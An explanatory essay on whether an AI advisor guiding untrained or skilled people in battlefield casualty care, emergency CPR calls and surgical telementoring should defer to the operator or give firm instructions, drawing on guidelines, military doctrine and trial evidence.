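# How an AI advisor should behave when guiding people in real-time field operations

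## What a remote advisor does and who is involved

A remote advisor guides the actions of someone in another place. Emergency call-takers do this when they talk a caller through CPR, the chest compressions that keep blood moving after a heart stops. Experienced surgeons do it when they watch a colleague operate over a video link and point out where to cut. Software has long helped with this work, mostly through checklists and scripts. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also hold the conversation, so the advisor may now be a machine. People disagree about how such a machine should behave. It could defer to the person on the scene, who can see and touch the patient, or give that person firm orders. It could also object when the person is about to make a mistake, or pass its advice to a human expert who does the talking.

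In a hypothetical case, a shell fragment has torn open a soldier's left thigh, and he is bleeding heavily. The platoon's medic is busy with other wounded, the radio picks up only static, and the only person free to help is a rifleman with no medical training. The rifleman has a tourniquet, a strap with a rod that tightens it until blood stops flowing into the limb. He also has a phone with an app that works without a network and speaks through an earpiece. The rifleman is the *operator*, the person who carries out the actions, and the app is the *advisor*.

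### The guidance cycle

Guidance of this kind runs in a cycle: perceive, advise, confirm, act, check. Each step can fail in its own way.

To *perceive*, the app has to find out what is wrong. It asks where the blood is coming from, and the rifleman answers that it is the left thigh. Unless a camera or sensor adds information, the app has only his answer to rely on. He may have missed a second wound under the body armor, or gunfire may have garbled half of what he said. If the app records the wrong injury, its advice will fit that injury instead of the real one.

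Next the app *advises* him to put the tourniquet on the thigh above the wound and pull the strap tight. This advice may be medically wrong, since language models sometimes produce fluent nonsense. Even correct advice can be useless if it comes a minute late or uses a word he may not know, such as "proximal".

The rifleman should then *confirm* by repeating the instruction ("left thigh, above the wound"), so that the app can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the patient. This is usually called closed-loop communication. It takes a few seconds, and people under fire are tempted to skip it. They can also repeat an instruction without understanding it.

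Then he *acts*, which is the step the advisor controls least. He may fasten the strap over a pocket with something hard in it. He may stop turning the rod when his comrade screams, even though a tourniquet tight enough to work usually hurts a lot.

The last step is the *check*, in which the app asks whether the bleeding has stopped. If it has not, the cycle starts again, with a tighter strap or a second tourniquet beside the first. If it has, the rifleman should note the time and look again later, because moving a casualty can loosen the strap. In the dark, with blood already soaked into the trousers, he may not be able to tell whether the bleeding has stopped, and if he is frightened he may well say yes anyway.

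An earlier mistake can still be fixed as long as someone notices that the wound is still bleeding, but a false report of success ends the cycle while the patient bleeds. The same person describes the wound, ties the strap and reports the result, so one misunderstanding can go uncorrected through the whole cycle. This is a weakness of remote advice in general, and a doctor advising by phone would be in much the same position.

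### The people involved and the kinds of help

Other people are involved even when only the rifleman and the app can hear each other. The rifleman's platoon leader, as commander, can order him to drag the casualty behind a wall before he touches the tourniquet, or to leave the casualty and shoot back. Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), the US military's standard guidelines for treating the wounded at or near the point of injury, allows for this. While the enemy is still firing, it puts returning fire and taking cover first and limits medical care to little more than the tourniquet.

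If the radio recovered, a *remote expert*, a human specialist at a distance, could join in. UNITED24 Media's *A Surgeon in Kyiv Can Save a Soldier on Ukraine’s Frontline* describes surgeons in Ukraine who already work from hundreds of miles away to help save wounded soldiers. In a hospital, an operation also has a surgeon of record, the doctor formally responsible for it.

Another group decides, long before anyone is injured, what medical content the advisor may draw on. For Deployed Medicine, a US military reference app, the Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care reviewed and approved all the medical content, according to the Joint Trauma System's *Deployed Medicine App* (2023). The committee is made up of trauma experts from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. A soldier who follows an app built on such material is partly relying on a committee's judgment, and if he overrides the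 app, he is overruling people who had more time to think than he has.

An advisor can supply information, a recommendation, an instruction or remote control. These differ in how much of the decision stays with the operator. "Tourniquets go above the wound" is information. "A tourniquet would work better than a bandage here" is a recommendation, which names the better option but leaves the choice to the operator. "Put the tourniquet on now" is an instruction. Under remote control, the advisor would perform the task itself, as a surgeon does when operating through a robot in another city. The advisor on the rifleman's phone can't do this because it has no robotic arms to control. Surgeons use the word *telementoring* when a remote expert watches a local surgeon operate and gives live spoken guidance without controlling the instruments.

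Deployed Medicine belongs at the information end of this range. The Joint Trauma System presents it as a supplement that reinforces its users' existing training. But the kind of help a message gives depends on the reader's training as well as its wording. A medic can weigh a recommendation against what she knows, while the rifleman lacks that knowledge and will probably take even a hint as an order. A developer therefore can't leave the decision to him just by softening the app's language.

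### Deference, authority gradient, calibration and appropriate reliance

Much of the argument about advisors turns on a few terms, and the same case can illustrate them.

*Deference* is acting on someone else's judgement when your own differs. If the app's analysis favors a tourniquet but the rifleman insists on a bandage, the app defers by talking him through the bandage. The rifleman defers to the app when he thinks a bandage would be enough but uses a tourniquet because the app told him to.

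An *authority gradient* is the difference in perceived standing between two parties. It affects whether the party with lower standing speaks up and whether the other listens. The rifleman sees that the blood is still flowing but keeps quiet because the app's voice in his ear sounds like a doctor's. If a colonel were in his place, the gradient may reverse, with the colonel talking over the app.

*Calibration* is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. Suppose the app reports 90 percent confidence that the tourniquet has stopped the bleeding for each of a hundred casualties. If the app is well calibrated, the bleeding has stopped in about ninety of them.

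*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, the rifleman tightens the strap when the app tells him to, but refuses when the app mishears him and directs him to the uninjured leg.

Calibration describes the advisor and appropriate reliance describes the operator, and neither guarantees the other. Even a perfectly calibrated app doesn't help an operator who has stopped listening to it. An operator who follows all of its advice will do well as long as the app is right, but has no protection against its mistakes.

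### Three settings

Remote advice matters most in military medicine, emergency response and surgery. The table lists the usual conditions in each. The last column is greatly simplified because the rules on responsibility vary between countries and, in surgery, between hospitals.

| Setting | Operator's skill | Time available | Quality of the link | Who is legally in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
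| Military | From no medical training to a combat medic | Minutes for heavy bleeding, then hours or days if evacuation is late | Often weak, jammed or absent | The commander for the mission; medics treat under protocols that military doctors approve |
| Emergency response | From an untrained caller to a paramedic or firefighter | Minutes | Usually a working phone or radio, often voice only | An incident commander directs the crews; nobody commands a caller |
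| Surgery | A qualified surgeon, perhaps new to the procedure | Hours for the operation, minutes or less if something goes wrong | Usually a video link arranged beforehand | Normally the local surgeon of record |

Evidence from one row does not easily apply to another. A surgeon with a steady video link can argue with a mentor, ask for a reason and decline the advice. A caller kneeling over a relative whose heart has stopped can do little of that. The rifleman may have no human mentor to argue with.

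Disasters make civilian work more like the work in the military row. *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes earthquakes, large accidents and attacks in which a handful of medics face far more victims than they can treat. The medics have to do *triage* quickly and in chaotic conditions, deciding the order in which casualties get treatment or evacuation. DARPA says present methods cannot reliably predict who needs life-saving care first.

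### Why delayed evacuation and jamming create the demand

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military planned around the "golden hour", the aim of getting a casualty to advanced care within sixty minutes of injury. When that works, whoever reaches the casualty first only has to stop the bleeding and keep the airway open until the helicopter arrives. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military trying to shed ‘paper-based’ triage systems* reports that military officials now call the golden hour a "foregone luxury in a large-scale combat operation". They point to Ukraine, where drones and contested airspace have exposed the weaknesses of the older way of moving and treating the wounded. Ukraine's response has included underground "stabilization points" toward the front line.

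The Pacific poses a similar problem. The golden hour is hard to maintain there, so leaders of the Army's 18th Theater Medical Command are experimenting with ways to prolong care, according to *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (Stassis, 2026). *Marines fielding new tech for prolonged medical care on the battlefield* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Marines are also preparing for prolonged care, with mobile refrigeration for blood, ultrasound machines and power generation.

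Equipment of that sort needs someone who knows how to use it, and a long wait also makes the medicine harder. The rifleman needs a short script in the first ten minutes, but by the sixth hour he faces problems that scripts cover less well. His comrade can lose the leg if a tourniquet stays on that long, and loosening it at the wrong moment can restart the bleeding. The rifleman may also have to manage fever or pain, or make a decision about water, and a mistake may not show for some time.

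The obvious remedy is to call a doctor, but jamming can prevent that. Military planners speak of "denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited" communications. The enemy may block the signal, or the unit may keep its radios silent to avoid revealing its position. A program that runs on the phone itself still works. An AI advisor should be compared with a surgeon in Kyiv when the link works, but with an untrained man guessing when it doesn't. Even a rather mediocre advisor could be better than his guesses. It could also be worse, if it confidently gives wrong advice when he would otherwise have done something simple and sensible.

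### What exists in late 2026

In 2023, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US research center that works for the military, made an early attempt at the rifleman's app. Its prototype, CPG-AI (Clinical Practice Guideline-driven AI), was for soldiers with no specialized medical knowledge who must look after injured comrades for long periods. APL's *Designing Conversational AI to Provide Medical Assistance on the Battlefield* describes how the team built it. They wrote careful prompts for a general language model, then translated TCCC's flowcharts into machine-readable form and added the text of more than 30 military clinical guidelines on burns, blunt trauma and other conditions.

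CPG-AI followed the order of treatment in the flowcharts and used a language model to converse with the user. It could infer the patient's condition from what the user said, lead the user through the steps for common injuries, and stop to answer questions. These functions cover the perceiving and advising parts of the guidance cycle. The laboratory describes no step in which the soldier repeats an instruction back. Sam Barham, who led the project, compared a language model to a precocious two-year-old, with great strengths and terrible weaknesses that nobody can tell apart beforehand. He said the prototype was not battle-ready. Language models have improved enormously since 2023, so CPG-AI is now of interest mainly for its design. Many later systems face the same choice of how much to leave to the flowchart.

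The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, had a different complaint, that American medics still do triage on paper. They have to keep measuring each casualty's heart rate and blood pressure for signs of blood loss. With many casualties, this leaves less time for treatment, and nobody has an overview of all the casualties. In February 2026 the unit and its Army partners offered $999,000 in prizes for a device that would improve on this. DefenseScoop reports that the device had to be rugged and light, run for at least 72 hours and predict dangerous symptoms, and that companies had to expect orders of up to 15,000 units in the first year of production. *Rescue Reimagined* (Hepburn, 2026), the Army's announcement of the contest, adds that the device had to suit both medical and non-medical users and work where communications fail.

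*Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine* (Hepburn, 2026) describes a May 2026 trial in Poland of sensors meant to detect internal bleeding and unstable circulation. The organizers chose six of the 198 proposals companies submitted. The vendors trained soldiers to use the equipment, and Army units staged a mass-casualty scenario. Combat medics attached sensors to the casualties at the point of injury, and evaluators followed the casualties through successive treatment points to see whether the devices could detect these conditions. The Army will use the results to decide whether to adopt a device as a regular program. Hepburn writes warmly about the demonstration but gives no figures for missed injuries or false alarms, so the paper shows that soldiers tried the devices in a realistic exercise but gives little evidence of how far they should trust an alert.

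These sensors mainly help with perceiving, so they give the user information more than instruction. A medic who learns that a casualty is bleeding internally knows what to do next, but the rifleman does not. In Ukraine, an app called ALICE, which Business Insider reported on in September 2026, has separate modes for medics and for people without medical training. The split makes sense because a medic may want only a dose or a reminder, and can judge the answer, while a novice may need to hear which way to turn the rod. A medic also deserves more deference, because if she rejects the app's advice she may well have seen something it missed, which is less likely with the rifleman. A drawback of separate modes is that someone in a panic can choose the wrong one.

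*Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings* (Hassan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for places where war has disrupted health care and standardized guidance is lacking. It was built on a platform that requires little programming. Field Care GPT operated alongside first responders in a field exercise with no mobile signal, according to slides from the US Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS). Dr. Kolesnikov told the American College of Surgeons that AI in Ukrainian casualty care has gone from limited practical use to a wide range of tasks over the course of the war. Many of those tasks, such as finding the wounded, assessing the terrain on the way to them, and fitting artificial limbs afterwards, are very different from talking a soldier through applying a tourniquet.

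DARPA is running the American contest closest to the rifleman's case. The agency wants algorithms that give guided medical support at the point of injury and capture the data doctors will need during the patient's long recovery. Qualification closed on December 1, 2026. Teams must submit their final algorithms by March 1, 2027, and DARPA plans to announce the prizes on March 26.

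## The view that the person on the scene should decide

An advisor and an operator will eventually disagree, so a designer has to settle beforehand who decides. One long-standing view is that the operator should. The advisor recommends what it thinks best, gives a reason, and then helps with whatever the operator chooses. Surgeons have written this rule into their guidelines for remote guidance, and armies follow something like it when they leave decisions to the officer on the spot, though both groups developed it for human advisors.

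The first argument for this view is that the operator can examine the scene directly. She can feel for a pulse, roll the casualty over, or look around to see where the shooting is coming from, so if she objects, she may well have noticed something the advisor missed.

The operator also has more to lose than the app. A rifleman who kneels in the open to tighten a strap may be shot, while the app faces no such danger. It seems wrong for the app to decide how much risk he should run when it runs none. But the casualty has more at stake than the rifleman and may be unable to speak, which weakens this argument.

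The link to the advisor can also fail partway through an operation. An operator who has been making the decisions can carry on without it, but one who has followed instructions without understanding the reasoning will not know how to continue.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. A hospital board can question a surgeon and withdraw her right to operate, and a commander can discipline a medic, but nobody can hold software accountable in these ways. It is unfair to take the decision away from the operator if she will be blamed for the result.

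The argument that the operator perceives more than the advisor is likely to weaken as cameras and sensors improve. An advisor may one day detect more than the operator does, especially inside the body. Better sensors need not weaken the argument from accountability, because the operator would still have to explain a death.

This view allows the app to tell the rifleman plainly that a bandage will probably not stop bleeding this heavy, but the app may not mislead him or withhold its help to make him change his mind.

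### How surgeons have divided responsibility

Surgeons had to settle the question once video links made telementoring practical. *The Difference between Telemedicine and Surgical Telementoring*, from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), sets three conditions. The remote expert and the local surgeon must already know each other's skills, they must have prepared together within an educational framework, and the local surgeon must be able to manage the patient's disease without the expert. The expert's job is to help a competent surgeon adopt a new technique, with a safe plan to fall back on if anyone becomes uneasy. Deferring to such a surgeon does little harm, since at worst the patient gets the older operation.

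The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes telementoring from two arrangements in which the remote surgeon works the instruments through a robot. In telesurgical support, the remote and local surgeons share an operation and pass control back and forth. In full telesurgery, the remote surgeon does everything and no surgeon is in the room.

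| | Telementoring | Telesurgical support | Full telesurgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the remote surgeon does | Guides by voice and by drawing on the screen | Operates the robot for part of the procedure | Performs the whole operation |
| Who has primary responsibility | Local surgeon | Local surgeon | Remote surgeon |
| Who responds in an emergency | Local surgeon | Local surgeon | Local staff other than surgeons |
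| Must the two sides settle beforehand how to share liability? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does Japan allow it? | Yes | Yes | Not at present |

The middle column is surprising because the local surgeon has primary responsibility even though the remote surgeon may do the cutting and take the lead when necessary. Responsibility seems to depend on the ability to finish the operation, not simply on who is cutting. For telesurgical support, Mori and colleagues require a local surgeon with a certificate in robotic surgery, and a hospital with the staff and equipment to complete the procedure another way, such as by opening the abdomen. Responsibility passes to the remote surgeon only when nobody on site could take over.

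The local surgeon and the head of the local hospital are responsible "in principle" for the results of telementoring, but the two sides can adjust this default and should discuss the details and put them in writing first. The decision to stop is less negotiable. If it becomes hard to keep the patient safe, the local surgeon or the local staff must promptly decide whether to suspend the session, and the guidelines give the remote expert no role in that decision. The local team monitors the patient's heart trace and blood pressure, but it is only "desirable" that the remote expert can see them too. The remote expert may therefore lack information needed to make the final decision.

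The American surgeons DuCoin, Redan and colleagues (2026) also leave decisions to the surgeon in the room, whom they describe in *Defined Protocols Help Ensure Surgical Telementoring Is Safe, Scalable* as the "primary operator, decision-maker, and surgeon of record". Their viewpoint appeared in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons but does not necessarily reflect the college's opinions. They argue that telementoring raises fewer legal difficulties than telesurgery and is easier to extend to many hospitals. These are real advantages, but they should also make a reader a little suspicious, because a rule that leaves responsibility with the local surgeon suits remote experts and their insurers whether or not it is best for patients.

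The American College of Surgeons' *Telementoring Checklist* (2026), which accompanies the viewpoint, sets out steps for applying the principle. The remote expert gives "verbal guidance only", and the local surgeon is fully responsible for the operation. She confirms each instruction before acting on it, and the expert avoids directing any maneuver beyond the local surgeon's credentials. If the technology fails, she proceeds alone, so the sample hospital policy admits only surgeons with credentials to perform the procedure independently. The operative note records the expert's name, the scope of the guidance and any interruption in the link, for use in any inquiry.

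All this assumes that the advisor is also a person who can answer for bad advice. The checklist calls for a licensed physician with malpractice insurance that covers telementoring. The local surgeon may carry the responsibility, but the physician advising her also has a license at stake. An app has no license, so unless its developer or the organization that issued it agrees to answer for its advice, "full responsibility" means that the operator alone bears the consequences of advice she may have been unable to check.

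Accountability is unclear in places even between human surgeons. *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026) points out that each step toward more remote control moves accountability away from the bedside. When the surgeon and the patient are in different countries, most legal systems lack clear rules on who is liable, which courts have jurisdiction and whether insurance covers the event. A volunteer surgeon advising a medic across a border would face some of the same uncertainty, and so would a company whose app a foreign army uses.

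### Mission command and the long screwdriver

Armies have a similar rule, called mission command, under which a commander states the aim and leaves the method to the people on the spot. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to Prussian reformers who rethought command after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and responded better to threats and openings when they could act on what they knew. Under the German version, leaders were expected to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant violating earlier directives, which goes further than anything in the surgical guidelines.

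The manual also quotes an American regulation of 1905, under which an officer should avoid detailed instructions when an order will take a long time to arrive, or when he cannot foresee the conditions in which others will carry it out. He should stress the objective and leave the means open. The same applies to an AI advisor on a bad radio link, because the casualty may be somewhere else by the time the advisor has finished describing a step.

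Better communications have in some ways made it harder to leave decisions to the person on the scene, though they were supposed to make it easier. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) collected complaints from American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan whose superiors could watch them on live drone video and directed them from far away. A retired lieutenant colonel called this a "5,000-mile-long screwdriver". A special operations captain was hunting an escaped insurgent when a brigadier general, four levels above him, radioed to tell him where to put individual soldiers. Another officer recalled people hundreds of miles away choosing the roads for his vehicles.

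The live video also misled commanders. During Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan, they watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. An officer in that battle told Singer that people watching drone video focus on what it shows and neglect what it doesn't, which is often more important. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* similarly warns that greater connectivity may persuade senior commanders that they see enough to dictate tactics.

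Singer also gives the generals' case. A commander knows his own intent best, can change a plan when circumstances change, and will have to answer for a strike that kills civilians. Surgeons make the same appeal to accountability, but here it favors the distant party. Whoever the institution will blame has a reason to want control, and in an army that may well be someone far from the scene.

Singer's interviews and anecdotes show that distant officers interfered and that some badly misread what they saw, but not how often interference helped. A 2017 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that the doctrine of mission command is only one possible answer to how much control to exercise, and not always the right one.

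The comparison with medical advice is also imperfect. A general and a captain have roughly the same expertise, so the captain's better view of the scene usually decides the matter, but a trauma surgeon knows a great deal that a rifleman does not. Singer's stories are a good reason to distrust a remote advisor's account of what is happening, but a much weaker reason to distrust its advice on what to do about it. Enthusiasts for mission command also tend to forget that it requires subordinates who are competent and have trained in making their own decisions.

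At least one military AI project follows the same principle almost completely, with the AI recommending and then yielding. *Train the Trainers* (Yarlagadda, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, developed with a US Army health center, for helping soldiers in psychological distress near the front. The supporter who operates it is a soldier who has been through therapy, returned to duty and trained to support others. Several AI programs suggest how serious the symptoms are, which calming techniques to try and when to send someone to a professional. The supporter decides whether to consult the programs, what to make of their suggestions and when to call for help, and the distressed soldier never deals with the AI directly. However, a conversation about distress usually leaves more time for judgement than a bleeding artery does.

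### What telementoring achieves with the local surgeon in charge

Any harm from leaving authority with the local surgeon should show up in surgical results. All the evidence concerns human experts advising remotely, and most of it compares an expert on a screen with an expert in the room.

Studies of telementored surgery are reassuring on the whole. Erridge, Yeung and colleagues (2019) reviewed 66 studies in *Telementoring of surgeons*, but only 12 compared telementoring directly with mentoring in person. Seven of those found no difference in outcomes, and none of the studies found worse results for patients after telementored surgery. Bilgic, Turkdogan and colleagues (2017) found 11 comparative studies in *Effectiveness of Telementoring in Surgery Compared with On-site Mentoring*. All 11 reported similar complication rates, and nine reported similar operating times. The two reviews searched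 much the same literature, so neither is really independent support for the other.

Yadav and colleagues describe how Hinata's team in Japan tested remote guidance for robotic removal of the prostate. The remote expert had a three-dimensional view, an overview camera and a way to draw on the image. The team compared the first 30 patients whose surgeons had remote guidance with patients whose surgeons had a mentor beside them, and found no significant difference in operating time, complications, early continence or how often cancer was present at the edge of the removed tissue. With so few patients, the comparison would probably have detected only a large difference in complications.

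*Telementoring versus face-to-face mentoring in the training of scleral fixation surgery* (Lucatto, Prazeres and colleagues, 2023) is the largest randomized trial here, though it involved no patients. The 132 participants were eye surgeons and trainees who had never used a particular technique for stitching an artificial lens in place, and each tried it once on a model eye. The same mentor guided half of them in person and the other half from another room. Two surgeons scored the recordings without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 18.9 out of 21 with the mentor present and 18.7 with the mentor remote. The success rates were 98.5 and 95.5 percent, with one failure in the in-person group and three in the remote group, one of which came from a fault in the video transmission.

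Participants rated communication slightly lower with a remote mentor (4.77 out of 5) than with one in the room (4.94). Among surgeons more than 13 years past residency, those with the remote mentor also scored lower than those with the mentor in the room. Perhaps they were less comfortable with the equipment, or more willing to disregard a mentor on a screen. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, and the finding comes from an exploratory analysis that barely reached statistical significance. It still deserves a follow-up, because people who hold this view would defer most readily to experienced operators.

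In *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair* (Carruezzo, Goglia and colleagues, 2026), three trainee surgeons in Italy performed 45 hernia repairs on real patients. They were randomly assigned no active mentor, a mentor at the table, or a remote mentor who saw through the trainee's smart glasses and spoke into the trainee's ear.

| | No active mentor | Mentor at the table | Remote mentor |
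|---|---|---|---|
| Local anesthetic given correctly | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Spermatic cord isolated correctly | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Average operating time | 45 minutes | 44 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Patients with a hematoma (a pool of blood under the skin) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The surgeon who judged whether each step was correct was also the remote mentor, so the impressive results in the first two rows may be biased. The hematomas could easily be due to chance. The extra 15 minutes are harder to dismiss, and would matter far more to a bleeding patient than to one having a planned hernia repair.

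The trainees in this trial reported that remote advice had changed their surgical strategy in 14 of the 15 operations, so an operator who is free to decide can still follow the advisor nearly every time. The trainees also lacked final authority, because a senior surgeon stood at the table throughout, with instructions to step in if the patient was at risk or the trainee could not safely continue. *Surgical tele-mentoring using a robotic platform* (Faris, Harfouche and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar safeguard in a US Navy pilot of 15 robotic operations. The expert sat about a thousand feet away, the link never dropped and there were no complications during surgery. But a fully capable surgeon was always in the room, performing operations that were routine for that surgeon, and there was no comparison group.

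Tou, Au and colleagues are more cautious in *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)*. They looked for studies that compared remote with in-person mentoring in robotic bowel surgery and found none. They rated the evidence for telementoring "very low" and recommended only that trainers could consider it in selected cases. For a surgeon's first robotic operations they want a mentor physically present, though this advice rests on expert opinion alone. Their conclusions do not really contradict those of Erridge and colleagues, who drew on many kinds of surgery. The studies so far have not shown harm, but few were large enough to detect it.

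A more basic limit is that these comparisons change where the mentor is but leave the formal division of authority much the same. None of them compares a remote expert who defers to the surgeon with one who has the final say. They therefore support the claim that surgeons can do good work with remote advice while remaining in charge, but they cannot show that the work is good because the surgeon remains in charge.

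That stronger claim may still be right over the long run, because people learn by deciding. Yadav and colleagues worry that surgeons may come to depend on remote help, just as pilots' manual skills can decline when an autopilot routinely corrects their errors. They want programs to specify when the help will be withdrawn. A former drone squadron commander similarly told Singer that a lieutenant who grows up believing that the people watching the screens are smarter will one day be a colonel who has to make decisions without the experience. A medic who only obeys an app for three years could be just as unprepared.

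### When the operator could not manage alone

The view is weakest for the operator who most needs advice. SAGES requires the local surgeon to be able to manage the patient without the expert. The rifleman could not, so by that standard talking him through a tourniquet is not telementoring. The American College of Surgeons would also exclude him. Mori and colleagues set no specific requirements for the local surgeon, but they are still writing about surgeons. The trials do not cover operators like him either, and Faris and colleagues state that they did not test remote mentoring of less trained people.

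Most of the original case is weaker for such an operator. The rifleman sees more than the app, but he may not understand what he sees. He may think a dark stain spreading slowly through a trouser leg is less urgent than a small, bright, messy wound. If the phone dies, he has no skill of his own to fall back on, only the guidance he has already received from the app. It would also be unjust to hold him accountable for choosing the wrong treatment, since nobody trained him to choose.

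One reply is to keep the operator's authority but narrow the task. The peer supporters in the prototype that Yarlagadda and colleagues describe are not clinicians and do not diagnose. They have full authority over a limited job, which includes recognizing when to hand over to a professional. This is sensible when a professional is available, but it does not help much when there is no radio and a casualty may bleed to death in minutes.

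A better reply is to divide the decision according to who knows what. If the rifleman says that the wound is in the right leg, not the left, or that bullets are hitting the ground beside him and he has to move first, the app should accept this at once, because he can observe these things and the app cannot. If he says that a bandage will do because the wound does not look too bad, he is making a medical judgement, and his presence at the scene gives that judgement very little extra weight. To tell these cases apart, the app has to ask why he disagrees, which takes a few seconds and requires him to be fairly calm. Dividing the decision this way also abandons the general rule that the operator is entitled to the last word on everything merely because he is there.

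He has the final say in practice, since the app cannot stop him from reaching for the bandage. A designer can control how hard the app argues before he decides and what it does afterwards. What works for a competent surgeon is a poor guide to how hard the app should argue with a novice, but the surgeons' rule still seems right for what it should do afterwards. Once he has refused the tourniquet, an app that keeps arguing while he fumbles with the dressing is worse than one that tells him to push the bandage hard into the wound, lean on it with his full weight and keep the tourniquet within reach.

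## The view that the advisor should give firm instructions in an emergency

Emergency call-takers and surgeons start from almost opposite assumptions. When a woman phones to say that her husband has collapsed, the call-taker tells her to get him flat on the floor, put her hands on his chest and push, without offering her a choice of treatments. People who want an AI advisor to give commands usually have a call like this in mind.

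Supporters of this view argue first that a novice has no medical judgement for the advisor to defer to. Fear also makes it harder to act, even for people with training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven young doctors and medical students about sudden emergencies for *When Seconds Count*. Some recalled that they knew what to do but couldn't do it. Others had checked every step so many times that they wasted the most important minutes. If people with medical training freeze like this, a frightened rifleman probably will too.

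Deliberation also takes time. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10 percent for every minute without CPR. Two minutes spent discussing options would have to improve the decision a great deal to justify the delay, and when a heart has stopped there is very little to decide. A short order is easier to follow than three options, which the operator has to remember and compare when she should be acting.

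Accountability was a reason to leave authority with the surgeon, but here it is a reason for the advisor to give firm instructions. A caller who did what a trained call-taker told her did not choose the treatment, and she should not have to wonder for years whether she chose wrongly.

This argument supports giving novices firm instructions when time is short and the right action is well known. It has little bearing on how to advise a surgeon halfway through a long operation.

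### How call-takers give CPR instructions

The call-taker first gets the address and sends an ambulance, then asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. The American Heart Association's *Public Safety Answering Point Recommendations* treat these two questions as sufficient. If the answer to both is no, CPR instructions should start immediately, a rule the association calls "No-No-Go".

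Callers can have trouble answering either question correctly. Some don't know the word "conscious", so the call-taker may ask instead whether the patient is awake or responds to touch. The word "normally" matters because a person whose heart has just stopped may keep gasping for a while, and a caller may report the gasps as breathing.

Next the caller has to get the patient onto his back on the floor, which can be the hardest part. Then she places her hands and starts to push, counting the compressions aloud. The call-taker can hear from the counting that she has started and how fast she is going, so it covers both the confirming and checking steps of the guidance cycle. He stays on the line and urges her to continue.

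Farquharson and colleagues listened to 200 Scottish calls from 2019 and 2020 in which call-takers had given these instructions. Someone performed CPR in 188 of them (94 percent), which is impressive given that most callers were the patient's husband or wife, though elsewhere up to a third of callers do not start CPR even when instructed. The evidence that CPR had begun was often weak. In 87 of the 188 calls it was the caller's word, and in another eight the call-taker assumed it.

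The median time from the caller confirming that the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally to the first compression was 151 seconds. The American Heart Association's target is under 120 seconds, measured from an earlier point, when the call-taker has the address. Callers who thought the patient was too heavy took a median of 136 seconds to get the patient flat, compared with 33 seconds for the others. Once told to start CPR, callers who worried about doing harm took 110 seconds to begin, compared with 51 for the others, and callers who did not know how to do it took 127 seconds, compared with 49.

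A call-taker who gives firm instructions still has to listen, because he must learn what is stopping the caller before he can deal with it. If a woman can't lift her husband, a louder order won't help her, and she needs to hear how to roll him off the bed. A caller who is afraid of hurting the patient needs one sentence of reassurance.

The two-question rule also flags many people whose hearts are beating. In *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing*, Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues (2010) screened 5,433 cases in which call-takers had opened a set of CPR instructions, and 1,992 of the patients, more than a third, were not in cardiac arrest. Call-takers accept these errors because unnecessary compressions may hurt or break a rib, while a missed arrest is usually fatal. Decision theorists turn this imbalance into a formula for when to act. The same rule would be reckless for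 a treatment that could kill a healthy person.

### Whether the instructions save lives

The American Heart Association's *T-CPR Taskforce* attributes as much as half of all bystander CPR to phone instructions in places where call-takers give them. Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, report that bystander CPR more than doubles the survival rate. They strongly recommend that call-takers give instructions but rate the certainty of the evidence for this as very low. Emergency services that instruct callers well may also do other things well, such as sending ambulances quickly.

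The randomized trials address a narrower question, whether callers should give compressions alone or stop regularly to breathe into the patient's mouth. Rea and colleagues ran the largest of the early trials, in London and two counties of Washington State. Once a caller agreed to help, the call-taker opened a sealed envelope containing one of two scripts, with instructions to give either 50 compressions in a row or repeated cycles of two breaths followed by 15 compressions. The analysis covered 1,941 patients.

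| | Compressions only | Compressions and breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Caller gave compressions | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Patient survived to leave the hospital | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Survival when the heart was the cause | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Survival when something else was the cause | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. In the recordings, almost a tenth of the callers given the longer script stalled at giving breaths, a step the shorter script left out, which may explain the difference. Of those callers, 46 heard the instruction but never gave any breaths, and 49 gave breaths but got no further.

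An earlier trial had found survival of 14.6 percent with compressions alone and 10.4 percent with breaths added, again too small a difference to rule out chance. BMJ's *Chest-compression-only CPR encouraged for out-of-hospital arrest* (2011) reports that when researchers pooled three trials, survival was 14 percent with compressions alone and 12 percent with breaths added, or one extra survivor for every 41 patients. Bray and colleagues considered four trials but thought them too different and too prone to bias to pool. Most of the trials also used the old pattern of 15 compressions to two breaths, which guidelines have since dropped.

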